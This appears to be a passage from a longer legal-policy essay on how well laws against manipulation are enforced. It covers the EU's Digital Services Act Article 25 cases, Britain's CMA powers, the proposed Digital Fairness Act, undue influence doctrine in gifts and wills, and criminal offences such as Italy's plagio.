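Article 25 of the DSA comes closer to a general ban on manipulation than anything in American federal law. It forbids online platforms to design or operate their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A breach requires neither intent nor harm. The Commission enforces the article against the largest platforms, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, and national authorities supervise most of the others.

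The second paragraph greatly narrows the ban by excluding practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Subscription traps, fake timers and pre-selected extras are commercial practices, so they fall under the directive, while designs that pressure people into sharing personal data fall under the GDPR. Article 25 also applies only to online platforms, which are services that store and publish what their users post. The fitness app would be exempt on both grounds, since it sells its own subscriptions and hosts no public posts.

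Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is left with platform conduct that affects neither a purchase nor personal data, and this category may be smaller than it looks. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to "transactional decisions", a term authorities have come to read broadly. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the Commission's new proposal would confirm that continuing to use a service counts as such a decision. On that reading, consumer law covers a feed designed to keep people scrolling, and Article 25 may not apply to it.

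The carve-out was a sensible attempt to stop two authorities from punishing the same conduct under different standards, but it leaves the best-known dark patterns outside the EU's best-known ban on them.

### The Article 25 cases

Few matters have tested the article, and some of those often linked to it rest mainly on other duties.

| Matter | Theory | Stage in early December 2026 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
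| X, blue checkmark | The mark misled users about whether X had verified an account | Fined in December 2025; X went to court | €45 million, within a total of €120 million |
| Meta, reporting tools | Needless steps and dark patterns discouraged reports of illegal content | Binding commitments, 30 November 2026 | None |
| Meta, addictive design | Features such as autoplay and infinite scroll | Preliminary findings, July 2026 | None so far |
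| Temu and Shein | Questions about dark patterns and other duties | Information requests, June 2024 | None |

The case against the social network X is the clearest use of Article 25. A blue checkmark on the service, then called Twitter, once meant that staff had confirmed the identity of a notable person or organisation. After Elon Musk bought the company, anyone could get one by paying. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings in July 2024. In December 2025 it decided that the checkmark deceived users because X did not meaningfully check who was behind an account.

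The carve-out did not block the case, because a reader deciding whether to trust an account is not buying anything from X. But the violation was deception, which is the easier part of Article 25 to prove. The Commission could compare what the mark appeared to mean with what X checked, without having to explain where persuasion becomes manipulation.

The Meta case came closer to that question. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings that the tools for reporting illegal posts on Facebook and Instagram imposed unnecessary steps and extra demands on users, and used dark patterns that might confuse or dissuade them, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. But it alleged breaches of separate duties to provide simple reporting and a working appeals process, and cited dark patterns as part of the evidence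 that the tools were not simple.

Users had needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach Meta's tool for reporting illegal content. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026), Meta agreed to cut this to two, stop asking users for a legal explanation and remove "emotionally manipulative language", such as prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting. The last change is a rare case of a regulator getting wording removed because it was manipulative rather than false.

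Meta has four months to make the changes and pays no fine. The case had been open since April 2024. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, describes commitments as the Commission's increasingly preferred way to end DSA cases, and notes that TikTok settled an advertising transparency case the same way in December 2025. Binding commitments are stronger than the informal promises that consumer authorities often accept, because the Commission can fine a company for breaking them. But they leave open the legal question of how many clicks are too many, which no court or final decision has settled.

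In July 2026 the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta over features that keep people on Facebook and Instagram. It wanted Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and fines could reach $12 billion, according to Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026). The case parallels the example of the teenager who plays for two hours a night, and it could become the most important case about manipulation that involves no purchase.

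Its legal basis is probably mainly the DSA's requirement that the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create, rather than Article 25. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes the year's enforcement as a test of those risk assessments. The Commission used the same duties on 3 December, when it issued preliminary findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists missing measures, such as ways to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk.

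These duties are easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. The Commission can ask whether the company studied a risk and took reasonable steps to reduce it, without having to prove that a feature distorted anyone's decision. But the duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 25 has mattered little for Temu and its rival Shein. The Commission asked both about dark patterns in June 2024, but the DSA case it opened against Temu that October focused on illegal products, addictive design and the way the site recommends goods. Consumer authorities handled the fake discounts and the spinning wheel, as the carve-out requires.

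### Fines under other laws

Counting fines for manipulative design under any law gives much larger sums. In January 2022 the French data protection authority, CNIL, announced fines of €150 million against Google and €60 million against Facebook because their sites let visitors accept cookies with one click but required several to refuse. In 2023 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €345 million for several failures in its handling of children's data, including designs that nudged young users towards less private settings. Only part of that fine can be attributed to those designs.

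Google's cookie banner was a dark pattern by any ordinary definition. French law requires that refusing consent be as easy as giving it, so CNIL could judge the banner by counting the clicks each took, without a theory of manipulation. As in the FTC's case against Amazon, the question was whether a person had properly agreed to something specific.

A researcher who looked only at Article 25 would therefore greatly underestimate how much Europe does about manipulative design. But the use of other laws doesn't fully explain the weak enforcement. The directive has covered fake timers since its national versions took effect, and no other law was being used against them in its place, yet one shop in ten still had them in the 2023 sweep. For ordinary shops, the more likely problem is that checks are too rare and penalties too small. Authorities do act against the largest companies, but the cases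 take two years or more and many end without a fine.

### Britain's direct fining powers

Britain kept the directive's rules after leaving the EU, but until 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to go to court to enforce them. This made even simple cases slow. In late 2022, the CMA began investigating the mattress seller Emma Sleep over countdown timers and discount claims, but it did not start High Court proceedings until 2024.

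Since 6 April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has let the CMA decide for itself whether a company broke consumer law. The CMA can order compensation and impose fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. The Act also makes some cases easier to prove. If an offer leaves out important information, such as a compulsory fee, the CMA no longer has to show that the omission was likely to change anyone's decision.

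After reviewing more than 400 businesses, the CMA opened its first eight cases in November 2025 and sent warning letters to 100 other companies. It asked whether the ticket sellers StubHub and viagogo, two driving schools and Gold's Gym had left compulsory fees out of the first price they showed. It also asked whether sales at the furniture retailer Wayfair ended when the site said they would, and whether two electrical retailers had added optional services to customers' orders by default.

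The CMA could check all of these practices on the screen, and all of them affected what people paid. They were sensible first cases for an authority testing new powers, but they provide little evidence about whether it could use those powers against emotional pressure or addictive design.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to repeal the 2005 directive and move its contents into a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. The Commission now wants to handle the most widespread breaches itself, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

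Article 10 of the proposal would extend the DSA's ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every business that deals with consumers online. It would cover the fitness app and make the DSA's carve-out matter much less. Authorities would still have to argue about what manipulates people, so the more useful change is probably a new section of the blacklist for deceptive designs. A leaked draft listed ten such designs, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026).

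The Commission could also add new designs to the list as companies invent them, without waiting for Parliament and the member states to pass another law. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but think it should cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. Others may object that the power already goes too far, because EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for the legislature, and a ban that applies in all circumstances may be an essential element.

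In a statement carried by EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three retail trade associations responded by asking lawmakers to focus on effective enforcement and avoid new burdens on companies that already comply. They have an interest in fewer rules, but the 2023 sweep supports part of their argument, since a shop that ignored one blacklist entry for years may not obey a longer list. The Commission's enforcement role would help most against large companies operating across borders, and national authorities would still have to deal with the rest.

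Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the new regulation, which would apply a year after entering into force. The DSA took 22 months from proposal to adoption. At that pace, the new regulation would not apply until autumn 2029.

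## How well do undue influence law and the crimes modelled on it work?

Public authorities brought nearly all the cases described so far, but undue influence law depends on private lawsuits, in which people ask a court to undo their own gifts or contracts, or heirs challenge a will. "Undue influence" has a broader meaning in this body of law than in the EU's 2005 directive.

Undue influence law deals with manipulation more directly than most consumer law does. In 1807 the English judge Lord Eldon said the question was how a giver's intention "was produced", not whether she knew what she was doing. A person who fully understood a gift when she made it can therefore still get it back.

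### The convent case

In 1871 Miss Allcard, a wealthy merchant's daughter, joined an Anglican sisterhood that did charitable work, and gave it everything she owned. She became dissatisfied with its rules, left in 1879 and later sued for her money. The Spectator, a British magazine, reported in February 1887 that the case had drawn much public attention. Trial evidence showed that she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer. The sisterhood's rules required poverty and obedience, so nobody needed to threaten her.

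The Court of Appeal's *Allcard v. Skinner* (1887) became the classic authority on influence of this kind. Lord Justice Lindley said that if someone makes a small gift to a person she trusts, a court needs some proof that the recipient used the influence. But if the gift is "so large as not to be reasonably accounted for" by friendship, family ties, charity or other ordinary motives, the recipient has to justify it. Allcard still lost, because a majority of the judges thought she had waited too long to sue, about six years after leaving.

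Judges have disagreed about whether the recipient must have done something wrong. Lord Justice Cotton said in Allcard's case that a court can intervene without finding any wrongful act, and Sir Martin Nourse quoted him in *Hammond v Osborn* to correct what he called "continuing misconceptions" about the doctrine. Shortly before that judgment, however, Britain's highest court had said that undue influence means someone has misused their influence. The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, because a judge can infer misuse from the circumstances without proof of any particular conversation.

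### Trust and a transaction that needs explaining

The fullest modern account of undue influence is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), a ruling on eight appeals. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for her husband's debts or his company's, and later said he had improperly influenced her to sign.

Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the judges supported, explained that a claimant may prove actual undue influence, meaning overt pressure such as an unlawful threat. If she has no direct evidence of pressure, she can rely on presumed undue influence. She must prove that she trusted the other person to look after her affairs, or that he had gained some other ascendancy over her. She must also show that the transaction is hard to explain by ordinary motives. The judge may then infer that the other person abused his position, unless he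 produces evidence to the contrary.

An 1881 case shows how much this helps. An impoverished father persuaded his children to pledge their future inheritance to secure his mortgage debts. There was no direct evidence of what he had said to them. But none of the children was fully independent of him or seemed to understand business, so the judge expected him to justify the arrangement. He did not come to court, and the children won.

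The rule applies only to suspicious transactions because otherwise, Lord Nicholls said, parents would have to justify every Christmas present from a child. The worse the transaction is for the vulnerable person, the better the explanation has to be.

In some relationships, including solicitor and client, doctor and patient, and parent and child, judges presume influence and nobody may argue otherwise, but the transaction must still call for an explanation. Marriage is not one of these relationships, because there is nothing strange about a wife giving her husband a large benefit. A wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts is not normally suspicious in itself either, since the family may live on what the business earns.

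The suspected manipulator usually has the best evidence. The presumption deals with this problem, which regulators also face. A father who stays silent about how he got his children's signatures will probably lose, while a company may well win without explaining its cancellation screens if the authority has to prove their effect on customers. But the presumption would not help the fitness app's customers, because they do not trust the company to manage their affairs. Lord Nicholls noted that even a bank and its customer will not normally have a close enough relationship.

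### What the bank guidance changed

In *Etridge*, banks were claiming the houses of wives whose complaints were about their husbands. The House of Lords had already decided, in *Barclays Bank v O'Brien*, that a bank can lose its security if it ignores the risk that a husband has pressured or misled his wife. The court suggested that a bank representative should meet the wife privately, warn her and urge her to take advice.

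Banks did not hold these meetings, for fear of later arguments about what a manager had promised. They asked for a letter from a solicitor instead, and the solicitor often worked for the husband as well. The wives' lawyers argued that the advice was frequently perfunctory, that everyone knew it, and that the system was "a charade". Lord Nicholls called the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals. He set out what a bank should do in future if it relies on a solicitor:

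- Write to the wife directly, explain that the solicitor's letter will stop her disputing the guarantee later, and ask her to choose a solicitor.
- Send the solicitor the husband's financial details, including his current debts and the terms of the new loan.
- Tell the solicitor about any suspicion that the husband has misled or pressured her.
- Get written confirmation that the solicitor has explained the documents and their practical consequences.

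The solicitor must see the wife without her husband and explain that she could lose her home and become bankrupt, and that the decision is hers alone.

A bank must take these steps whenever it knows that one partner is guaranteeing the other's debts. It does not have to find out how much the guarantor trusts the borrower, or whether the borrower has done anything wrong. The rule also extends beyond couples. In an earlier case that Lord Nicholls cited, the court held that a bank should have been on its guard when a junior employee who owned no shares in her employer's company guaranteed its overdraft without limit and put up her flat as security. The courts are still working out the details. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) lists a Supreme Court decision from June 2025, *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*, among the leading cases.

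This is a clever way to enforce a rule about private pressure. The bank has money at stake, so it has a strong reason to comply without a regulator watching, and it keeps records that a judge can check years later.

However, the steps make sure that a wife understands the guarantee, but not that she wants to give it. If her husband has told her that he will leave unless she signs, she can listen to a perfect explanation and sign anyway. Lord Nicholls admitted that the steps would not ensure that wives were free from undue influence, and thought that only a ban on such guarantees would. He rejected requiring solicitors to certify that a wife was acting freely, because the questioning would be intrusive, expensive and inconclusive. Once the bank has the solicitor's letter, it can normally enforce the guarantee, and a wife whose solicitor advised her badly has to sue the solicitor.

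### Signs of overpersuasion

American courts have gone further in describing what excessive pressure looks like. Donald Odorizzi, a Californian primary school teacher, was arrested in June 1964 on charges of homosexual activity. Police questioned him and released him on bail. He had not slept for 40 hours when his school's principal and the district superintendent came to his flat. According to his complaint, they told him that there was no time to see a lawyer and that the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest if he did not resign at once. He signed his resignation, and although the criminal charges were dropped the next month, the district refused to take him back.

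In the California Courts of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the judges rejected his claims of duress and fraud. The officials had a legal right to start dismissal proceedings, so threatening to do so was not duress, and he had not alleged that they knowingly lied. Nor did his job create a relationship of trust. The judges still thought he might have a case for undue influence, which they described as excessive pressure on someone vulnerable to it. They listed seven signs that tend to accompany it:

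- discussing the matter at an unusual or inappropriate time
- completing it in an unusual place
- demanding that the person finish the business at once
- stressing the bad consequences of delay
- using several persuaders against one person
- the absence of anyone to advise the weaker side
- telling the person that there is no time to consult advisers or lawyers

A court may treat the persuasion as excessive if several of these factors are present together. The judges cited a Michigan case in which an estate agent and four other people woke a landowner at one in the morning and told her that a sale would collapse unless she signed a commission agreement immediately.

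They also imagined the superintendent calling Odorizzi to his office a day or two later, explaining the same options, and giving him a night to think and a chance to see a lawyer. In that case, they thought, he could hardly have complained. The comparison is useful because the threat of dismissal stays the same and only the technique changes. Witnesses can describe when and where a meeting took place without knowing what anyone was thinking.

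But the case is weaker authority than its fame suggests, because the judges decided only that Odorizzi's allegations, if true, could support a claim. They also admitted that there were few decisions against people who persuade without misrepresenting anything, and they did not want to release everyone who regrets an agreement. In their example, a woman who buys an unfashionable dress because the saleswoman used "all her wiles" has to keep it.

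The signs also fit pressure applied in person better than pressure applied by a website. A fake countdown timer resembles a demand to finish at once, but an online shopper chooses when and where to shop and can usually ask a friend for advice. The fitness app's six screens would show few of the seven signs.

### Why English wills are harder to challenge

The Californian judges borrowed some of their language from an English will case of 1868, in which the judge told the jury that a person making a will "may be led but not driven". English courts still apply that standard, but they don't use the presumption for wills. A person who challenges a will must therefore prove coercion, even if the dead person trusted the main beneficiary and left them a surprisingly large gift. Judges of the time thought a spouse, a parent or even a lawyer could lawfully use their natural influence to obtain a legacy,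 as long as they didn't use coercion.

The difference between lifetime gifts and gifts by will can decide who inherits. Maitland Chambers' *Kenneth Hart & Ors v Susan Burbidge & Ors* (2013) summarises a case in which a mother gave her daughter and son-in-law money to buy a property, which cancelled gifts her will had set aside for her sons and others. The court found no evidence that the daughter had coerced her mother or turned her against her sons. Because the mother made the transfer in her lifetime, the judge could still consider the *Etridge* presumption. Had she left the same money to her daughter by will, the claim of undue influence would have failed for lack of evidence.

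One justification for treating wills differently from lifetime gifts is that a will costs its maker nothing while she is alive, whereas a lifetime gift can leave her poor. People also tend to leave money to those they trust, so a presumption based on trust could cast suspicion on many ordinary wills. The difficulty is that the person who made the will, who is the most important witness, is always dead by the time anyone sues.

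### The Rea family's case

The Court of Appeal's *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024) shows how much proof someone challenging a will needs. Anna Rea made a will in 1986 that divided her property equally between her children. Her daughter Rita moved in after Anna's heart attack in 2009 and became her main carer. In December 2015, weeks after two of her three sons stopped helping with her care, Anna made a new will leaving her house in south London to Rita. Anna died the following July, aged 85.

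The trial judge set aside the will in 2023. He pointed out that Anna was frail and depended on Rita, who had a forceful personality and had arranged the solicitor's appointment. Neither woman had told the brothers about the will. He also found that Rita had given untruthful evidence about how the will came about, and asked why she would lie if she had done nothing wrong.

The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, holding that each of these facts fitted persuasion at least as well as coercion. Rita might have lied, for example, to hide that she had lawfully encouraged her mother to make the will. Neither the solicitor nor the family doctor had seen any sign of coercion. Anna had told the doctor that she wanted Rita to have the house, and had changed her instructions at a meeting Rita did not attend.

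Lord Justice Newey said that coercion must be more probable than any other explanation. He added that courts will often be right to start by treating coercion as inherently unlikely, because potential beneficiaries are more likely to rely on affection, gratitude or persuasion. Earlier judges had explained this kind of reasoning with the example of an animal seen in Regent's Park. It takes better evidence to show that the animal was a lioness than that it was an Alsatian, unless it was seen next to an open lions' enclosure at the zoo.

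If a judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a daughter coerced her mother, a 45 percent chance that she only persuaded her, and a 15 percent chance that the will was entirely the mother's idea, the will still stands. Upholding the will was probably right on the evidence in the Rea case, since Anna seems to have known her own mind. The same approach is much harder on challengers when nobody independent saw the will being made.

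Challenges to wills for undue influence sometimes succeed. The Gazette's *Wills and undue influence* describes a case in which a woman signed a will with no lawyer or doctor involved. Her daughter, Ceri Jones, denied helping to prepare it, despite evidence that she had. Jones then distanced her mother further from family, friends, social workers and the police. The judge set the will aside despite what he called the high burden of proof.

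### The plan to let judges infer influence

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, thinks the burden is too high. *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) recommended letting judges infer undue influence when the evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect it. Judges would have to consider the suspected person's relationship with the dead person, the suspected person's conduct in connection with the will, and the circumstances in which the will was made. If a judge drew the inference, whoever was defending the will would have to show that the dead person had probably made it freely.

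This would make little difference to a beneficiary like Rita Rea, who could call the solicitor and the doctor as witnesses. It would matter most when the beneficiary is the only living person who knows how the will came about. At present, if that beneficiary stays silent or evades questions, the judge may be left with only suspicion, in which case the challenger loses.

The Commission also found that, instead of alleging undue influence, challengers were arguing that the dead person had not known or approved of what was in the will. Their real complaint was that the person had understood it but had not wanted it. Manipulators can also avoid the doctrine through marriage, which cancels an existing will in England and Wales and lets the surviving spouse inherit most or all of the property. Someone who persuades a vulnerable person to marry may therefore have no need to influence a will. The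 Commission also recommended abolishing the rule that marriage cancels a will.

Barristers had criticised the Commission's earlier suggestions for a presumption. In New Law Journal's *Wills update* (2017), Jonathan McDonagh said it was "very difficult to see what could be achieved". A dissenting judge in Delaware raised the opposite danger in 1998, that a person who has to prove undue influence did not happen will rarely be able to. An honest carer who was alone with the dead person could lose a legacy simply because she has no witnesses.

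Neither side has good figures. The Law Commission's *Wills Law Reform* (2025) estimates that more than 370,000 people a year die with a will in England and Wales, but it assesses the likely effects of the proposals only qualitatively because reliable data are lacking. According to Today's Wills and Probate's *Coercive control*, nobody knows how many claims of undue influence settle out of court. A success rate based on judgments alone would leave out the settled cases, which may be the stronger ones.

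The government has not decided what to do. The minister Sarah Sackman told Parliament on 30 June that it would take its time and respond in due course (Hansard, *Modernising Wills*, 2026).

### Do judges punish unusual wills?

American critics think undue influence doctrine already catches the wrong people. *The Myth of Testamentary Freedom* (Leslie, 1996) argues that courts covertly use undue influence and similar doctrines to enforce a moral duty to leave property to one's family. *Natural Objects and Testamentary Freedom* (Bennardo, 2024) warns that a person who leaves property to someone the law considers an unnatural beneficiary risks having the will invalidated. On this view, a judge or jury who finds a will strange concludes that someone must have manipulated its maker.

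Spivack (2010), in *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished*, tested her argument on a case that seems to favour the doctrine. Roger Jacobs befriended Rose Lakatosh, an elderly woman in Pennsylvania who lived alone and was estranged from most of her family. He visited almost every day and ran errands for her. She gave him power of attorney and left him all but $1,000 of her $268,000 estate in a will drafted by his second cousin. Jacobs used the power of attorney to transfer about $128,000 to himself and a girlfriend, while Lakatosh lived in squalor. After her death the court refused to accept the will.

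Spivack replied that the doctrine did nothing for Lakatosh while Jacobs was robbing her, and that it passed her money to relatives who had abandoned her, although Jacobs had at least kept her company for a time. She thought the court could have rejected the will on other grounds, and that letting Jacobs inherit would be acceptable if it meant getting rid of a vague rule that jurors use to impose their own ideas of a normal relationship.

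Her point about timing is persuasive, but it supports adding earlier protection, and abolition would not have helped Lakatosh either. Her argument about bias is harder to assess because it relies heavily on reported cases, which are unrepresentative. Most wills are never disputed, and the cases that reach a published judgment are often unusual.

Recent Californian figures suggest that judges and juries no longer strongly favour relatives. Across nearly 7,000 probate and trust cases, there was no meaningful link between the results and the parties' relationship to the dead person. California may not be typical, however, and the figures do not show how many unmarried partners or friends gave up a legacy under the threat of a lawsuit. Spivack counted such threats among the doctrine's harms.

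The strict English rule protected Anna Rea's decision to favour one child, and it would also protect a bequest to a friend or lover, but it protects careful manipulators too. A presumption of undue influence catches more manipulators, but it puts unconventional beneficiaries at greater risk, because judges decide what needs explaining by asking what ordinary people would do.

### Criminal versions

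A criminal offence can protect a victim while she is still alive, even if she cannot afford to sue. But prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and a defendant can go to prison. Three countries have tried to write such offences.

| Offence | What prosecutors have to prove |
|---|---|
| Italy, *plagio* (until 1981) | The defendant brought a person under his power and reduced them to total subjection |
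| France, abuse of weakness (2001) | The defendant exploited a minor, or a vulnerable or psychologically subjected person, and led them into a seriously harmful act or omission |
| France, psychological subjection (2024) | The defendant put or kept someone in subjection by serious or repeated pressure, or by techniques that can alter judgement, with serious harm to health or a seriously harmful act as the result |
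| England and Wales, controlling or coercive behaviour (2015) | The defendant repeatedly controlled or coerced a partner or relative, with a serious effect that he knew or ought to have known about |

The Italian offence came closest to a general crime of manipulation. Its one famous conviction came in 1968, when a court found that Aldo Braibanti, a writer and former member of the anti-fascist resistance, had subjugated two younger men. One of them, Giovanni Sanfratello, had lived with Braibanti by choice and denied being under his control. Sanfratello's family had put him in a psychiatric hospital. Many Italians saw the trial as a punishment for homosexuality and unconventional ideas.

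Braibanti's conviction is a much worse example of the bias that Spivack describes, because he lost his freedom, whereas wrongly setting aside a will deprives someone of an inheritance. The court convicted him on the theory that the supposed victim could not be believed about his own mind. Any law against hidden influence can run into this problem, because the victim's denial can be treated as evidence that the influence worked.

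In 1981 Italy's Constitutional Court struck down the offence. The constitution requires criminal laws to be precise, and the court found no reliable way to tell when one person's influence over another had become total subjection. The law therefore left too much to the discretion of individual judges. Sunstein objected to a general ban on manipulation for much the same reason.

France and England reduced the problem by adding more concrete elements to their offences. France's 2001 law, written with cults in mind, required prosecutors to show that the defendant had exploited the victim's weakness to bring about a seriously harmful act. A 2024 law made it a crime in itself to put someone in a state of subjection, if this seriously damages their health. It refers to techniques that can alter judgement, which is close to a definition of manipulation, but the required harm means it does not come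 close to covering ordinary advertising.

The English offence is limited to people in a close personal relationship. The effect counts as serious only if the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially affects her daily life. A court can much more easily examine whether a woman stopped working or seeing her friends than whether she was in "total subjection". The offence is in regular use, though police record many more cases than end in a conviction.

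A low conviction rate would be unsurprising even if most reports were true. Much of the conduct happens at home, and the victim may still love, fear or depend on the defendant. In a civil case about a gift, the recipient can lose because he fails to explain a suspicious transaction. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to make the jury sure that the defendant applied the pressure.

### One victim at a time

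People bring undue influence claims mainly because they stand to gain a lot by winning. The Rea brothers were fighting over a London house, and the wives in *Etridge* could have lost their homes. But such claims are expensive. The Rea litigation began in 2017 and took two trials and three appeals. One of the appeal judges called the outcome "a tragedy for the whole family" when he sent the case back for a second trial.

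Several American states have tried to give heirs a better reason to sue, because a claim often costs far more than they are likely to recover. These states have created new presumptions, allowed claims for undue influence as a form of elder abuse, and increased what a defendant who acted in bad faith must pay. In the Californian cases, people who used these newer rules recovered a larger share of the most they could have won than those who relied only on the traditional doctrine. Some of the difference may arise because lawyers probably choose the newer claims when the evidence of abuse is strong. The newer claims can also lead to two lawsuits about the same conduct.

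The traditional remedy, like a refund order against a company, does little to deter manipulators. A court that sets aside a gift returns the property, so a manipulator who loses is usually no worse off than before, apart from the legal costs.

This weakness would be much greater against a business with many customers. Suppose the fitness app's customers could somehow use the doctrine. Each of the 100,000 has lost $75, so hardly anyone would pay a lawyer, and each customer who sued would have to show that the company had overcome her judgement. If 1,000 sued and won, the company would return $75,000 and keep more than $7.4 million.

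## Which explanations fit the enforcement records?

The records suggest many reasons why a ban on manipulation might go unused, some of which contradict each other. The table compares ten rules on the features those reasons depend on. "Political cover" means enough support from politicians and the public for officials to bring cases without risking their agency's budget or powers.

| Rule | Visible evidence of a breach | Proof of an effect on the mind | Who can bring a case | Money at stake | Political cover | Result |
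|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US subliminal policy | Only in slow playback | No | FCC | Almost none | Little interest either way | No penalties |
| FTC unfairness, against persuasion | Advertisements yes, harm no | Yes, in practice | FTC | Hard to measure | Lost in 1980 | No rule and no ruling |
| FTC unfairness, against charges | Yes, on bills | No | FTC | Customers' losses | Usually | Large settlements |
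| ROSCA | Yes, on screen | Mostly no | Public authorities | Refunds and penalties | Both parties | $2.5 billion from Amazon |
| EU directive of 2005 | Usually, on screen | Not for the blacklist | Mainly national authorities | Mostly small fines | Yes | Many redesigns |
| DSA, Article 25 | Yes, on screen | Deception or impaired choice | Commission and national authorities | Up to 6 percent of turnover | Yes | €45 million from X |
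| French cookie rules | Yes, by counting clicks | No | Privacy authority | Large fines | Yes | €210 million from Google and Facebook |
| Undue influence, lifetime gifts | The transfer, not the pressure | A judge can infer it | Givers and heirs | The whole gift | Not needed | Claimants can win without direct proof |
| Undue influence, English wills | Rarely | Coercion | Disappointed heirs | The estate | Not needed | Occasional wins |
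| Italy's *plagio* | Rarely | Total subjection | Prosecutors | None, but prison | Contested | One famous conviction, then abolition |

No single column separates the rules that are enforced from those that are not. The FCC does not have to prove what a subliminal flash did to viewers' minds, and the FTC can prove most ROSCA breaches from a company's screens. Yet the subliminal policy has produced no penalties, while ROSCA has produced billions of dollars.

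### Vague wording

Courts have blocked or struck down some bans because their wording was vague. Italy's Constitutional Court struck down the ban on *plagio* for that reason. In 2022 California's legislature voted unanimously for a children's online design law that restricted dark patterns, with penalties of up to $7,500 per child for an intentional violation. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the law took effect. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, kept the restriction on hold because it did not clearly define the conduct it prohibited. The ruling is preliminary, but more than three years after the vote California still could not enforce the restriction.

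The FCC's policy, however, names a specific technique and has never led to a penalty, while the FTC has won large sums using the single word "unfair". Some of the FTC's critics think it has succeeded only because judges seldom examine its theories. *The Federal Trade Commission* (2016), a paper by policy advocates who want tighter limits on the agency, attributes this to the agency's power during investigations, which pushes companies to settle. Epic did settle, but Orkin went to court over its termite contracts and lost.

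Companies also have less to fear from a vague unfairness standard, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company the first time it calls a practice unfair. Vagueness seems most likely to undermine a ban that carries heavy penalties, or prison, from the first case.

### Hidden breaches and the burden of proof

Some manipulation leaves almost no evidence. Only a mother and her daughter may know what the daughter said about the will, and a television viewer cannot report a message she did not see. But bans can also go unenforced when the evidence is visible. The "RATS" footage was public, and no station paid a fine. Anyone can catch a fake countdown timer by reloading the shopping page, yet European officials found fake timers in more than a tenth of the shops they checked in 2023.

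The law can also make up for missing evidence, as it does in England for gifts but not for wills. Judges apply versions of the same doctrine to the same kinds of families and pressure, but only people challenging a will have to prove coercion, and they usually cannot. This comparison is the closest thing to an experiment in these records, although part of the difference in outcomes may arise because someone who made a gift, unlike someone who made a will, can often testify.

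Consent rules also lighten the burden by letting judges examine the request for consent instead of the person who answered it. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) describes a dispute between the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony and a web publisher whose cookie banner offered the buttons "Accept all", "Accept & close x" and "Settings". An administrative court in Hannover held that these options were not enough for valid consent. By March 2026, European authorities had issued 833 fines, totalling about €3 billion, to companies without a sufficient legal basis for using personal data. Many of those cases did not involve manipulative design, but they show how much authorities can fine companies that have to justify their use of data.

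A light burden of proof does not guarantee enforcement cases. The FCC has had one since 1974, and national authorities have had one for fake timers since the EU directive took effect. A light burden seems to help a lot when officials are already looking for breaches, but very little otherwise.

### Who complains, and which cases officials choose

Heirs look hard for manipulation because they may win a house. Consumers rarely have as much to gain, and US federal law gives them little help because only the FTC can sue under Section 5. State laws on unfair and deceptive acts and practices (UDAP) do let individuals sue and recover their lawyers' fees (Cox, Widman and Totten, 2018, *Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement*). However, a motivated complainant is neither necessary nor sufficient for enforcement. California's privacy agency pursued Honda after its own review of connected cars, while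 two senators with strong reason to press the "RATS" complaint failed to secure enforcement.

The best recent evidence on how officials choose cases comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Eric Holzman, Nathan Marshall and Brent Schmidt used public records requests to build a database of formal SEC investigations, including those that ended quietly without charges. Their results, presented in University of Colorado Boulder's *Who Gets Investigated?* (2026), show that the SEC was more likely to investigate companies that showed signs of breaking rules, that analysts, journalists or litigants had criticised, or that had just had a conspicuous event. Lawsuits and corrections to published accounts were especially strong triggers.

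SEC investigations that began mainly because outsiders were criticising a company were less likely to end in charges. Marshall thinks the agency opens some of them to avoid looking negligent. SEC lawyers' promotions also depended more on opening investigations than on how the cases ended.

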